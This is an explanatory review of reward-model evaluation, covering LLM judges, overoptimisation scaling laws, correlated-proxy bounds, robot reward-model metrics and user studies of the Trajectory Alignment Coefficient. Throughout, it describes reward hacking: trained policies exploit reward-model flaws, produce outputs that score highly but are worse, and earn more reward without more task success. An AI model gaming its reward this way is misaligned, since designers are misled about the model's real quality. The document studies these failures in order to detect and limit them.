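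The training experiments are stronger evidence because they deliberately change the judge's reasoning. The researchers trained one 8-billion-parameter judge to give correct verdicts and another to give correct verdicts with matching reasons. Their accuracy on HelpSteer3 was almost the same, at 72.9% and 73.1%, but the first had a spurious correctness of 45% and the second 35%. The language model trained with the first judge averaged 57.6 and the one trained with the second averaged 59.7, up from 53.9 before training. With 14-billion-parameter judges, the averages were 59.4 and 61.7. Training a judge on verdicts alone can even make its reasoning worse. This training raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's accuracy by 1.4 points, but it also raised its spurious correctness by 7 points.

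The reference explanations are a weak point. Gemini 3 Pro wrote them and also decided whether each judge's reasons matched them, so the measure partly favors judges that reason like Gemini. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest spurious correctness of all the models tested. A preference can also have more than one good reason, so a judge's reasons can differ from the reference and still be good. A judge's written explanation also may not be what produced its verdict, and only the verdict is used to train the language model.

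### Training away from the test data

Overoptimisation develops as training proceeds, whereas the causes so far can be present from the first step. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimisation pushes a language model towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data and that the reward model scores least reliably.

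Suppose one answer in 1,000 from the starting model has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above every answer without the flaw. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the flaw can lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Yet best-of-16 selection would return a flawed answer 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 would do so 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning can also make flawed answers common, even with a penalty of λ times the KL divergence from the starting model. The best policy under that penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If λ = 0.1 and flawed answers score 0.7 more than all the others, their probability relative to the others rises by a factor of e⁷, about 1,100, and about half of all answers end up flawed.

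This seems to conflict with Shang and colleagues' finding that errors on rare answers do little harm, but their guarantee covers only a limited amount of training. For the guarantee to hold over longer training, such answers must be exponentially rarer at the start.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2022, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As the language model moved away from its starting point, its gold reward first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off or fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to this law. In their simplified model, the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the improvement is at most

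σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of them relevant. No method can reliably pick an answer better than the best one it has information about, and the best of n draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is roughly σ√(2 ln n) above the average.

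If p is 1%, 1,000 comparisons allow an improvement of at most 2.5σ and a million allow at most 4.5σ, so a thousand times as much data less than doubles the limit. The same increase in data raises the useful KL divergence from about 3 to about 10, and moving further adds risk without raising the limit. The law fitted experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters with an R² of 97% to 99%. Those experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and optimised by best-of-N selection or by reweighting answers, so they didn't test PPO. The formula also predicts that improvement levels off, while real quality can fall, so it can help a designer decide when to stop but can't predict how much quality is lost by going on.

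### Proxies that correlate only at the start

A high correlation between a reward model and the true reward can mislead in the same way as high accuracy, because both depend on the data used to measure them. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) builds on a definition of reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues (2025), which measures the correlation r on the behaviour of the starting policy. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy, the imperfect reward, earns less true reward than the starting policy.

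Scale both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the starting policy. Let P be the new policy's average proxy reward. Liu and colleagues prove that

true improvement ≥ rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²),

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far behaviour has shifted. It is 0 for no change. If the new policy keeps only a fraction f of the starting policy's behaviour, in the original proportions, it is 1/f − 1.

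Suppose r is 0.9, proxy rewards follow a normal distribution, and the new policy keeps only the behaviour with the highest proxy reward.

| Behaviour kept | Average proxy reward | Guaranteed true improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Top 20% | 1.40 | 0.64 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.52 |
| Top 5% | 2.06 | 0.18 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | −1.78 |

The proxy reward keeps rising, but the guaranteed true improvement peaks and then turns into a possible loss. The last row describes the worst case. If the proxy's errors were independent random noise, as in one of Wen and colleagues' models, the top 1% would have an average true improvement of 2.4. A correlation of 0.9 is consistent with both outcomes, and which one occurs depends on whether the errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring answers.

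The theorem covers only policies that do things the starting policy sometimes does. For other policies, the correlation does not limit the error. This is how the Mirage reward described earlier could match the true reward on expert data and still train an agent that performs badly. Liu and colleagues train the policy against the worst true reward that fits the measured correlation. This makes the policy cautious about unfamiliar behaviour, but the designer has to choose a value for r without seeing the true reward.

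### Good evaluators and good trainers

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared the two roles directly in creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on pairs of stories ranked by Reddit votes and used it as the gold standard. They then trained smaller judges to reproduce its verdicts, some by giving only an answer and others by reasoning first. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size tested.

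The researchers used both kinds of judge for online DPO, in which the language model keeps writing new pairs of stories and learns from the judge's choice between them. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the language model trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. The average advantage was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of direct comparisons. Answer-only runs also lost fewer points between their peak and the end of training, an average of 60 compared with 130 for the other runs.

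Choosing the more accurate version of a judge can produce a worse language model. One reasoning judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better language model.

The results don't show that reasoning makes a judge a poor trainer, because the two kinds of judge also learned by different methods. The gold judge was also answer-only and came from the same model family, so it may share preferences with the answer-only judges. When a different model compared the best stories from two of the settings, the answer-only stories won only 42 of 80 comparisons. High ratings could also hide a loss of variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only run began with the same line.

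Moving further from the starting model sometimes improved results. When the researchers weakened the DPO setting that keeps the language model close to it, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122. Results also kept improving with larger answer-only judges, even when the judge was larger than the language model it trained. *Nemotron-Cascade* similarly reports its best conversation results with its largest reward model, and finds that vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more than the benchmark score.

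### What can be checked before training

Flat rewards are the easiest of these problems to find in advance. A designer can sample several answers to each training prompt from the starting model, score them, and compare the spread of scores within each prompt with the reward model's error. One way to estimate that error is to reword an answer without changing its content and see how much its score changes. This takes no training. Rewards that vary enough at the start can still saturate later, so the spread within each prompt is also worth recording throughout the run.

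The designer can also find bad reasons before training if the judge writes its reasons down and someone can supply good reference explanations. If the reward model outputs only a number, the designer can instead change an answer's formatting or length without changing its content and see whether the score changes. This finds only the shortcuts that somebody thought to test.

Evaluators can only partly anticipate overoptimisation. They can have the reward model pick the best of 1,000 answers and have people inspect the winners. This applies some of the optimisation pressure of training, with a KL divergence of up to 5.9, and would probably expose the one-in-1,000 flaw, but it can't expose a flaw in answers that the starting model would never write. It is also hard to predict when quality will peak. With a reasoning judge of fixed size, Raychev and colleagues' largest language model peaked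 at about step 130, a medium-sized one at about step 320, and the two smallest near the end of the run, at about step 460.

The reward does not show during training whether the language model is getting worse, since it rose steadily in both of *R-Align*'s runs. The designer needs to score fresh answers at regular intervals with a second judge that has different weaknesses, and save a copy of the language model at each check. For one of Raychev and colleagues' language models, the judge used in training could not have shown which copy to keep. The model reached a gold rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of a model trained with a judge that had received no special training.

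## Scores for robot reward models

General robot reward models take an instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", and a video of a robot's attempt, and estimate how far the task has progressed or whether it succeeded. Most are vision-language models with extra training on robot videos, and one model can serve many tasks and robots. Robometer gives each frame a progress estimate from 0 to 1 and a probability of success, while RoboReward gives the whole video a grade from 1 to 5.

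### Five scores and a clock

Suppose a robot tries three times to put a cup on a plate. It succeeds on the first try, drops the cup beside the plate on the second, and picks up a spoon instead on the third. A reward model's final progress estimates for the three videos are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7, respectively.

Value-order correlation (VOC) is the correlation, usually by rank, between estimated progress and time in successful videos. It is 1 when the estimates rise steadily and −1 when they fall steadily. If the estimates for five frames of the successful attempt are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, only the second and third are out of order, and the VOC is 0.9.

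Kendall's tau measures how well the model orders attempts of different quality. Robometer uses tau-a, which handles ties differently from the TAC's tau-b. The model orders two of the three pairs correctly but ranks the spoon above the dropped cup, so tau is 0.33. The gap between the success and the outright failure is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.

Mean absolute error applies to grades. If the correct grades are 5, 3 and 1 and the model gives 5, 3 and 4, the average error is 1.

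Precision is the share of reported successes that are real, and recall is the share of real successes that the model reports. Suppose 40 of 100 videos show a success, and the model reports 30 successes, of which 24 are real. Its precision is 24/30 = 80% and its recall is 24/40 = 60%.

A model that ignores the picture and reports only how much of the video has passed would get these results:

| Score | Result for the clock |
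|---|---|
| VOC | 1 |
| Kendall's tau across attempts | 0 |
| Gap between successes and failures | 0 |
| Mean absolute error, if it grades every attempt 5 | 2 |
| Precision and recall, if it reports every attempt as a success | 40% and 100% |

Its VOC is perfect even though it cannot distinguish success from failure. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) also object that any score that rises with time passes this test.

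Some real models behave rather like the clock. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 35 tasks for two-armed robots. Its Cycle-VOC metric measures whether a model's estimates rise when a successful video is played forwards and then fall when it is played backwards. The clock would score 1 on the first half and −1 on the second, an average of 0.

| Model | VOC | Cycle-VOC | Successes scored above failures |
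|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward-32B | 0.94 | 0.25 | 60% |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.83 | 0.43 | 31% |
| Robometer-4B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 81% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.99 | 0.96 | 90% |

TOPReward uses the probability that a vision-language model assigns to the task being complete. RoboReward's score of 31% understates its ability, because it grades only in whole numbers and the test counts ties as errors. Every model did poorly when the robot had to recover from a mistake. In one test, the model's estimate had to fall when something went wrong, rise while the robot tried to fix it, and then rise or fall depending on whether the fix worked. No model passed more than 39% of these cases.

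### Robometer

In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained their model on more than a million videos from 21 kinds of robot and from people. In expert demonstrations, the progress label for a frame is the fraction of the video that has elapsed, so a frame halfway through gets 0.5. Failed attempts have no such labels.

The researchers therefore also trained the model to pick the better of two videos. Software generated these comparisons without extra human labelling, ranking a success above a failure, a video of the instructed task above a video of another task, and a normal video above one that partly runs backwards. A test on 976 new videos from three institutions measured what the comparisons added.

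| Training | VOC | Kendall's tau | Success–failure gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| The same, with failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Tau doubled while VOC hardly changed. In another test, choosing a model by VOC would have led to the wrong choice. The general vision-language model Qwen3-VL, after fine-tuning on a set of robot failures and corrections, had a VOC of 0.73 and a tau of 0.10. Robometer, without that fine-tuning, had a VOC of 0.65 and a tau of 0.44.

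On the 976 videos, the next-best models after Robometer had a tau of 0.50 (RoboReward-4B), 0.47 (RoboReward-8B) and 0.45 (Robo-Dopamine, which ran without the goal image it normally gets). Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so most of its lead over RoboReward-4B seems to come from its larger data set. The labels behind these scores sort attempts into failed, suboptimal and successful, so they describe how well the task went rather than which attempt a person preferred.

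To test whether better scores lead to better robots, the researchers trained policies on two simulated tasks using versions of Robometer with and without the comparisons and failed attempts. The versions with higher tau and larger gaps trained policies faster. On a real robot arm, training with Robometer raised success on a simple task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward-4B. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward-4B left it at 20%. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the difference on the simple task (17 successes against 11) could be chance, but the difference on the two-stage task (14 against 4) is unlikely to be. The reward models also determined when an attempt ended, and RoboReward often ended attempts early by giving full marks for picking up the wrong object.

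### RoboReward

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) also had too few examples of failure for *RoboReward*, because most public robot data are successful demonstrations. They created failures by keeping a video but changing its instruction. For example, a robot that puts a pepper in a pot has failed if the instruction was to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. Language and vision-language models wrote the new instructions and checked the grades. Other grades came from RoboArena, where people watch robots attempt a task and score each attempt from 0 to 100. Together, these sources provided about 45,000 graded training examples.

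The test set has 2,831 examples. A person checked each one, but only to confirm that its grade matched a written scale of task completion. The researchers compared 22 models on the test set.

| Model | Error, all examples | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

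The competing models date from 2025, and newer general models are much better at this kind of task, as GPT-6.1 Sol's results in *RoboValue* show. RoboReward also had an advantage because it was trained on the same kinds of artificial failure that appear in the test. When the 4B model was trained without these failures, its overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, but its error on RoboArena's natural failures stayed about the same.

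A lower error doesn't guarantee a better ranking. Suppose three attempts deserve grades of 1, 2 and 4. A model that gives them 2, 3 and 5 has an average error of 1 but ranks them correctly, while one that gives them 3, 2 and 4 has an average error of only 0.67 but ranks the worst attempt above the middle one.

In simulation, a reward model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with the success of the policy trained on it, across three tasks. Most of the reward models were the same model saved at different stages of training, so including weak ones may have inflated the correlation, as it did for language models.

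Lee and colleagues also trained a real robot arm on two tasks, with 20 trials for each figure.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The policy trained with the more accurate reward model performed better on both tasks. But with only two reward models, a score unrelated to how well they train policies would rank them correctly half the time. In addition, the person in this experiment gave rewards for success rather than for the behaviour they preferred.

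Robot policies can also exploit reward models, which is the overoptimisation described in the previous section. In *Dream2Reward* (2026), many policies trained with Robo-Dopamine earned more reward as training went on but didn't succeed more often. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 evaluators for their survey and concluded that the best final scores are good enough for choosing between whole attempts. Rewards for individual moments are less reliable, because they follow the usual course of an attempt more closely than the actual state of the task.

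### Success is not preference

Measuring reward alignment requires labels that record what people prefer, but most of the scores above use task success. A robot can succeed at putting a cup on a plate even if it spills the coffee, which people would not prefer. The RoboArena part of RoboReward's test comes closer to measuring alignment because its grades start from scores that people gave.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, used RoboArena's human scores to rank attempts at the same task. They added up each reward model's rewards over each attempt and checked how often the totals ranked a pair of attempts in the same order as the human scores. For the three models they tested, the order matched on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for using tools. If there are no ties, these figures correspond to a TAC of 0.44 to 0.54 for picking up and placing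 objects and 0.04 to 0.24 for using tools.

In one of the researchers' videos, a robot had to lift a lid off a bowl without hitting the bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high rewards. The researchers tried to correct one of the models. Giving it written descriptions of common failures hardly helped, but showing it videos of real failures with suitably low rewards raised its accuracy by about 10%, even on tool use.

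### Precision and recall beside learning gains

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, report precision and recall as well as the results of training. They used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and measured the reward models on about 10,000 recordings from each group of tasks. The simulator supplied the success labels.

The training took place in a world model, a video generator that predicts what the camera would see if the robot made given movements. One version's training data included nothing from the test tasks, and another's included ten demonstrations from each group. Before training in the world model, the policy succeeded 46.4% of the time on tasks with new objects and 52.2% on tasks with new goals. The gains below are in percentage points.

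| Tasks | Reward model | Precision | Recall | Gain, no demonstrations | Gain, ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New objects | Qwen3-VL | 90.6% | 91.8% | −0.4 | +10.0 |
| New objects | Robometer | 94.3% | 94.8% | +3.6 | +18.4 |
| New goals | Qwen3-VL | 61.1% | 24.5% | +4.6 | +6.0 |
| New goals | Robometer | 27.5% | 8.9% | +9.6 | +1.0 |

Both reward models were accurate on new objects, but the policy gained little until the world model had seen those objects. Accurate scoring helps little if the world model's video shows something that would not happen. On new goals, Robometer missed 91% of successes, and most of the attempts it labelled successes were failures, but one of the two policies trained with it still improved by 9.6 points.

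This odd result may have arisen partly because the researchers measured precision and recall on simulator recordings, whereas the reward models scored generated videos during training. Chance may also have contributed, since each success rate comes from 500 test episodes and could differ from another by up to about six points through chance alone.

The evidence is better that poor rewards limited improvement on tasks with new goals. When the researchers gave the world model 500 recordings from each group and filtered out doubtful rewards, training with Qwen3-VL improved results by 33.4 points on new objects but only 11.2 on new goals.

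The filter replays any movements that Qwen3-VL judged successful, using fresh randomness in the video generator, and discards the attempt if the verdict changes. In the world model that had seen no demonstrations, the filter raised the average gain across four groups of tasks from 6.0 to 8.9 points. It can catch successes that appear by luck in one generated video, but not a mistake that the generator repeats.

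### What happens when the highest score wins

*Trusting Imagined Futures* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards for imagined movements with what happened when a simulated robot made them. The researchers took 384 starting situations in LIBERO, each with five short sequences of movements: the original training example and four possible replacements. A world model generated a video of each sequence, and a reward model scored the videos. The researchers then ran every sequence in the simulator and calculated its actual quality with a formula that combines progress, correct goal, handling, smoothness and safety. They chose the formula's weights themselves, so these quality labels are not human preferences either.

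The highest-scoring sequence replaced the original in 310 situations and was worse in 219 of them (71%). Average quality still rose slightly, from 0.444 to 0.460, because the total gain from better replacements exceeded the total loss from worse ones. Always picking the sequence with the highest actual quality would have raised the average to 0.487.

Choosing the highest-scoring of five sequences favours those that the reward model overrates. Training a reward model on recordings of the actual movements reduced the number of choices worse than the original from 219 to 165. Imagined videos therefore caused some of the errors, but many remained without them.

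Kong and colleagues then trained a second model, the auditor, to detect high scores that are likely to be wrong. Their method replaces the original sequence only if the new one scores clearly higher and the auditor's risk estimate is low. To test it, they selected 800 training examples with each rule and trained policies to imitate the actual movements.

| Rule | Replacements in the test | Worse than the original | Average quality | Policy success |
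|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 0 | 0 | 0.444 | 73.25% |
| Highest score | 310 | 219 | 0.460 | 74.23% |
| Highest score with a clear lead | 186 | 121 | 0.459 | 74.78% |
| Clear lead and low risk | 111 | 59 | 0.460 | 76.25% |

After the audit, more than half of the replacements were still worse than the originals. The average quality was the same as with the highest-score rule, but the policy succeeded two percentage points more often. Average quality therefore did not reflect something that mattered for training, possibly the harm from imitating bad examples. However, success on the tasks with new goals fell by one point compared with keeping the originals.

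The researchers also tried the method on recordings of a real robot, with 60 sets of five attempts. The audit raised the number of chosen attempts that completed the task from 45 to 47, and the number that did so without collisions or other faults from 35 to 42. In one set, two attempts both pushed a block across the target line, and the audit rejected the one that had hit an obstacle on the way.

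## User studies: does an alignment score save human effort?

A designer who can't train a policy on every candidate reward function could compute the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) instead. The score might make reward design feel easier, take less time or need fewer training runs, but someone first has to compare the trajectories. Two user studies, each with 11 participants who work with reinforcement learning, have tested the score.

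### Choosing between two reward functions

Muslimani and colleagues ran the first study in Hungry Thirsty, the grid world where Booth and colleagues had observed experts designing faulty rewards. All 11 participants had done research on reinforcement learning, and three had used it in their jobs. They read about the game, took a short quiz and reviewed 12 recorded trajectories, along with a ranking that the researchers presented as a domain expert's. All but two, who took an earlier version of the study, also played the game. They then compared reward functions in pairs and chose the one they thought better matched the expert's preferences.

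Every participant made four choices under each of three conditions. In the first, they saw only the two reward functions. In the second, they also saw each function's TAC. The third added a plot with lines connecting each trajectory's place in the expert's ranking to its place in the reward function's. Participants could look back at the expert's ranking and the video clips in all three.

A choice counted as a success if the chosen reward function produced better policies than the other one. The researchers trained agents on each function with three algorithms, 18 combinations of settings and ten random seeds, for a total of 540 training runs per function.

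| | Reward functions only | With the score | With the score and plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Workload (1 to 7) | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Mean time in seconds | 661 | 334 | 393 |

The workload figures come from a modified version of the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task feels. The improvements in success and workload were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not after the researchers corrected for making several comparisons.

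The paper's abstract describes these results as a 41% increase in success and a 1.5-fold reduction in workload. The means show slightly larger effects, with success rising by 28 to 30 percentage points (43% to 46% in relative terms) and workload falling by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7.

The abstract also reports that 82% of users preferred having the score. This figure comes from a vote on which of three conditions gave the most useful information, in which nine of the 11 participants chose one of the two conditions with the score. Random voting would produce nine or more such votes about 23% of the time. The vote on which condition made choosing easiest is more convincing, because all 11 participants picked a condition with the score, which random voting would produce only about 1% of the time.

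Individual results varied widely around the averages. Without the score, six of the 11 participants did no better than guessing. Six took longer without the score and still chose less accurately than with it. But three chose perfectly without it, and they were faster with the reward functions alone than with the score and plot.

### An answer key and eleven easy pairs

The researchers ranked the 12 trajectories themselves instead of asking a real expert. They ranked them by the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry, and they used the same measure to decide which reward function trained better policies. The score therefore gave participants information about the measure that would grade their answers. They could do well by picking the reward function with the higher score, without understanding either one. A real expert might make mistakes in the ranking or care about something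 the trajectories don't show, and the higher score would then be a less reliable guide. The study is good evidence that people will use an accurate score, but not that a score based on human judgement would be as accurate.

Most of the choices were also between a usable reward function and a very poor one. In 11 of the 12 pairs the paper lists, agents trained on the worse function averaged 1.1 to 1.6 steps without hunger in a 200-step episode, while agents trained on the better one averaged 30 to 52. The remaining pair was close, at 39 and 31.

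Those 11 pairs contain only five different bad reward functions, two of which appear four times each. Each reward function in the study is a list of four numbers, and the second number is positive in all five bad functions and zero or negative in all the others. This number appears to be the reward for being hungry but not thirsty, so a positive value would reward the agent for staying at the water, the mistake that Booth and colleagues had seen experts make. Choosing the function with the lower second number gives the right answer in all 12 pairs.

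Participants without the score were right only 65% of the time, so this fault is evidently hard to spot by reading the numbers. But the study mostly tested the same fault, so it can't show whether the score helps someone choose between two reasonable reward functions, which is the decision a designer faces after removing the obvious mistakes.

### Tuning eight weights for a lunar lander

In the second study, from *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, participants designed a reward function instead of choosing one. All 11 had a master's degree or doctorate and used reinforcement learning in their work or research. They set the weights of eight features in Lunar Lander. Four measure changes in the lander's distance from the pad, speed, tilt and leg contact with the ground. The others record use of the side engine, use of the main engine, a crash and a safe landing.

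This time the preferences came from one of the researchers, who watched 148 pairs of video clips and picked the better one in each, without seeing any rewards or other numbers. Participants reviewed 15 of these pairs and then adjusted the weights until they were satisfied.

The researchers randomly assigned six participants to work with the TAC and five to work without it. After every adjustment, both groups saw the returns of the two trajectories in each pair, so they could check whether the expert's choice had the higher return. This test is stricter than the first study's because the control group had the same information in a less convenient form.

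The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward function and tested them in 125 landings. A landing succeeded if at least one leg touched down on the pad. The table lists the participants in order of their final TAC.

| Final TAC | Saw the score | Successful landings | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | No | 0% | 79 |
| 0.41 | No | 0% | 54 |
| 0.42 | Yes | 0% | 16 |
| 0.61 | No | 0% | 21 |
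| 0.62 | Yes | 100% | 5 |
| 0.64 | No | 99% | 86 |
| 0.68 | No | 0% | 8 |
| 0.73 | Yes | 17% | 55 |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60% | 19 |
| 0.76 | Yes | 100% | 80 |
| 0.81 | Yes | 99% | 89 |

The average success rate was 0.63 with the score and 0.20 without it. The control group's standard error was also 0.20 because four participants' reward functions failed completely and the fifth's worked almost every time.

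The paper reports a p-value of 0.042 for the difference in success, from a one-sided test, which checks only whether the score helps. An exact calculation from the table gives 0.045, or 0.09 for a two-sided test, which also checks whether the score does harm. The result is encouraging but fragile, because the one-sided p-value would have been 0.21 if one more person in the control group had produced a perfect reward function. If the true success rates are 63% and 20%, a study would need roughly 20 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

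The group with the score also rated its experience of reward design slightly higher, at 5.8 compared with 5.0 on a seven-point scale. This gap could easily be chance, but in groups this small one experienced designer can noticeably change the average.

The evidence on workload is stronger. Average workload was about 31% lower with the score (2.81 versus 4.07), and the difference remains significant in a two-sided test. People with the score also reported less effort and frustration, and felt more successful. That feeling was not always justified, since two of the six people with the score produced reward functions whose agents landed on the pad 0% and 17% of the time.

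The score did not clearly reduce the number of adjustments, which averaged 44 with it and 50 without it. Individual totals ranged from 5 to 89, so the difference of about six has a standard error of about 21. The researchers concluded that tuning by hand is laborious even with the score, and then learned the weights from the expert's labels instead.

### What the score caught and what it missed

The three reward functions with the lowest TACs all contain an obvious error. One gives 20 points for crashing, and the other two reward the lander for moving away from the landing pad. None produced an agent that could land on the pad. A low score was therefore a good warning, but a designer still has to act on it. The participant with a final TAC of 0.42 could see the score but still stopped after 16 adjustments.

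The TAC poorly predicted which of the other eight reward functions, with scores from 0.61 to 0.81, would work. The two below show this clearly because they are very similar.

| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from pad | −1 | −1 |
| Speed | 0 | 0.1 |
| Tilt | −1 | −0.1 |
| Leg contact | 1 | 1 |
| Each engine | −0.1 | 0 |
| Crash | −10 | −10 |
| Safe landing | 10 | 10 |
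| TAC | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Successful landings | 0% | 100% |

The engine penalty is a likely cause. It is small, but it applies on every step that an engine fires. Ignoring discounting, 200 firings subtract 20 points, which equals the difference in reward between a crash and a safe landing. An agent trained on the first function may score higher by crashing quickly than by flying carefully to the pad.

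The same fuel penalty may even have raised the TAC. When both clips in a pair showed failures, the expert preferred a quick crash that saved fuel to a long hover that ended in a crash, and a fuel penalty helps a reward function rank such pairs the same way. Because the TAC weights all pairs equally, a designer could raise the score by adding this penalty while making landing less worthwhile.

The function with a TAC of 0.73 gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. Its 17% success rate could be a training failure, since the agent rarely receives any reward. It could also be a specification error, because the reward doesn't depend on where the lander comes down.

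### Which costs fell

Human effort and computing cost are separate, and a saving in one can come with an increase in another.

| Cost | Hungry Thirsty | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| Felt workload | Fell from 3.19 to 1.96, or 1.83 with the plot | 2.81 with the score, 4.07 without |
| Designer's time | Fell by 40% to 50% on average, not significant | No clear difference in the number of adjustments |
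| Labelling effort | Not counted; a formula ranked 12 trajectories | Not counted; one researcher judged 148 pairs |
| Computing cost | Not compared | Not compared |

Perceived workload was the only measure of effort that clearly fell in both studies. Every participant had access to the experts' labels, with or without the score, so the comparisons left out the effort of producing them. Muslimani and colleagues acknowledge that ranking the trajectories takes time and that their results don't include that time.

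In the first study, the score saved an average of 327 seconds over four choices, or about 80 seconds per choice. Sorting 12 trajectories takes about 30 comparisons, or ten minutes at 20 seconds each, so the score would start to save time overall at roughly the eighth choice. A designer who tries 40 sets of weights would save time, because the same labels can be used for all of them, but someone choosing once between two candidates would lose time. Judging the 148 pairs for Lunar Lander at the same speed would take about 50 minutes.

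Neither study measured whether the score saves computation, because no group designed rewards in the usual way, by training agents and watching them. The saving could be large, since checking 44 sets of weights with the TAC takes moments, while training on all of them would take 44 runs. But a designer who normally trains only five or six agents would save far less, and would still have to train on the final choice.

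### Getting more labels from an hour's work

The score moves part of the work from the designer to the labeller, so faster labelling would make it more useful. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested an interface in which people compare groups of behaviours instead of one pair at a time. Experts spent 21 minutes with this interface and 21 minutes with a pairwise one, and gave 86.7% more preferences with the group interface. At that rate, labels that take 50 minutes to collect with pairs would take about 27.

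The group interface also produced the better policy in seven of ten sessions. If both interfaces were equally likely to produce the better policy, the group interface would do so in at least seven of ten sessions about 17% of the time, and the researchers do not claim statistical significance. More preferences don't necessarily provide proportionally more information, because preferences from the same group involve the same few behaviours.

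People can also rate each trajectory separately, for example as bad, neutral or good. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, collected such ratings for two simulated robots in sessions of about an hour, and participants reported a low workload. Each person gave between 113 and 159 ratings per robot. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* later converted these ratings into pairs by treating the trajectory with the higher rating as preferred. For one robot, about 158 ratings per person became an average of 9,900 pairs.

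Sorting trajectories into rated categories produces far more pairs than anyone could judge one at a time, but one careless rating can affect over a hundred of them. The ratings also can't show which of two trajectories in the same category is better, and those may be the close comparisons that a designer most needs to settle.

### Spending training time on the best candidates

A designer can also keep testing reward functions by training, but stop early on the bad ones. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this in which a language model writes a set of candidate reward functions, and each candidate gets its own policy. The method trains one policy for about a hundredth of a normal run, measures how well it performs the task, and then selects which policy to train next.

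The difficulty is that early results can mislead. A method that commits too soon may choose a reward function that teaches the agent quickly but stops helping, while one that keeps trying everything leaves too little training for the best candidate. The rule that worked best in the experiments gives each candidate a priority number,

d × √n,

where n is the number of times the candidate has had a turn and d starts at the same value for all of them. The candidate with the lowest number goes next. If a candidate's average result is clearly worse than another's, even after a generous allowance for noise and further learning, the method doubles its d. A candidate with twice the d reaches the same priority number after a quarter as many turns, so one doubling cuts its share of training to about a quarter of an undoubled candidate's, and two doublings cut it to a sixteenth. No candidate is ever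 ruled out completely.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on six simulated control tasks, with 4 to 16 candidate reward functions at a time and enough computation for 5, 10 or 15 full training runs. They compared their method with the approach used in Eureka, which trains every candidate for the same length of time. With the largest budget, their method achieved a 56% higher task reward on average. With budgets of 10 or more runs, it also did better on average than reward functions written by human experts. They estimated that the equal-time approach needed up to eight graphics processors to reach the experts' level as quickly as their method did on one.

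Simpler rules, such as trying every candidate briefly and then continuing with only the best one so far, also did much better than training all candidates equally. They were less reliable with 48 or 96 candidates for a simulated four-legged robot. On average, they did not beat the human-designed reward in those tests, while the best rule still found an effective candidate.

The theoretical guarantee for that rule is narrower. It assumes that one candidate is at least as good as all the others throughout training, so it doesn't cover cases where a candidate starts out worse and later overtakes the rest.

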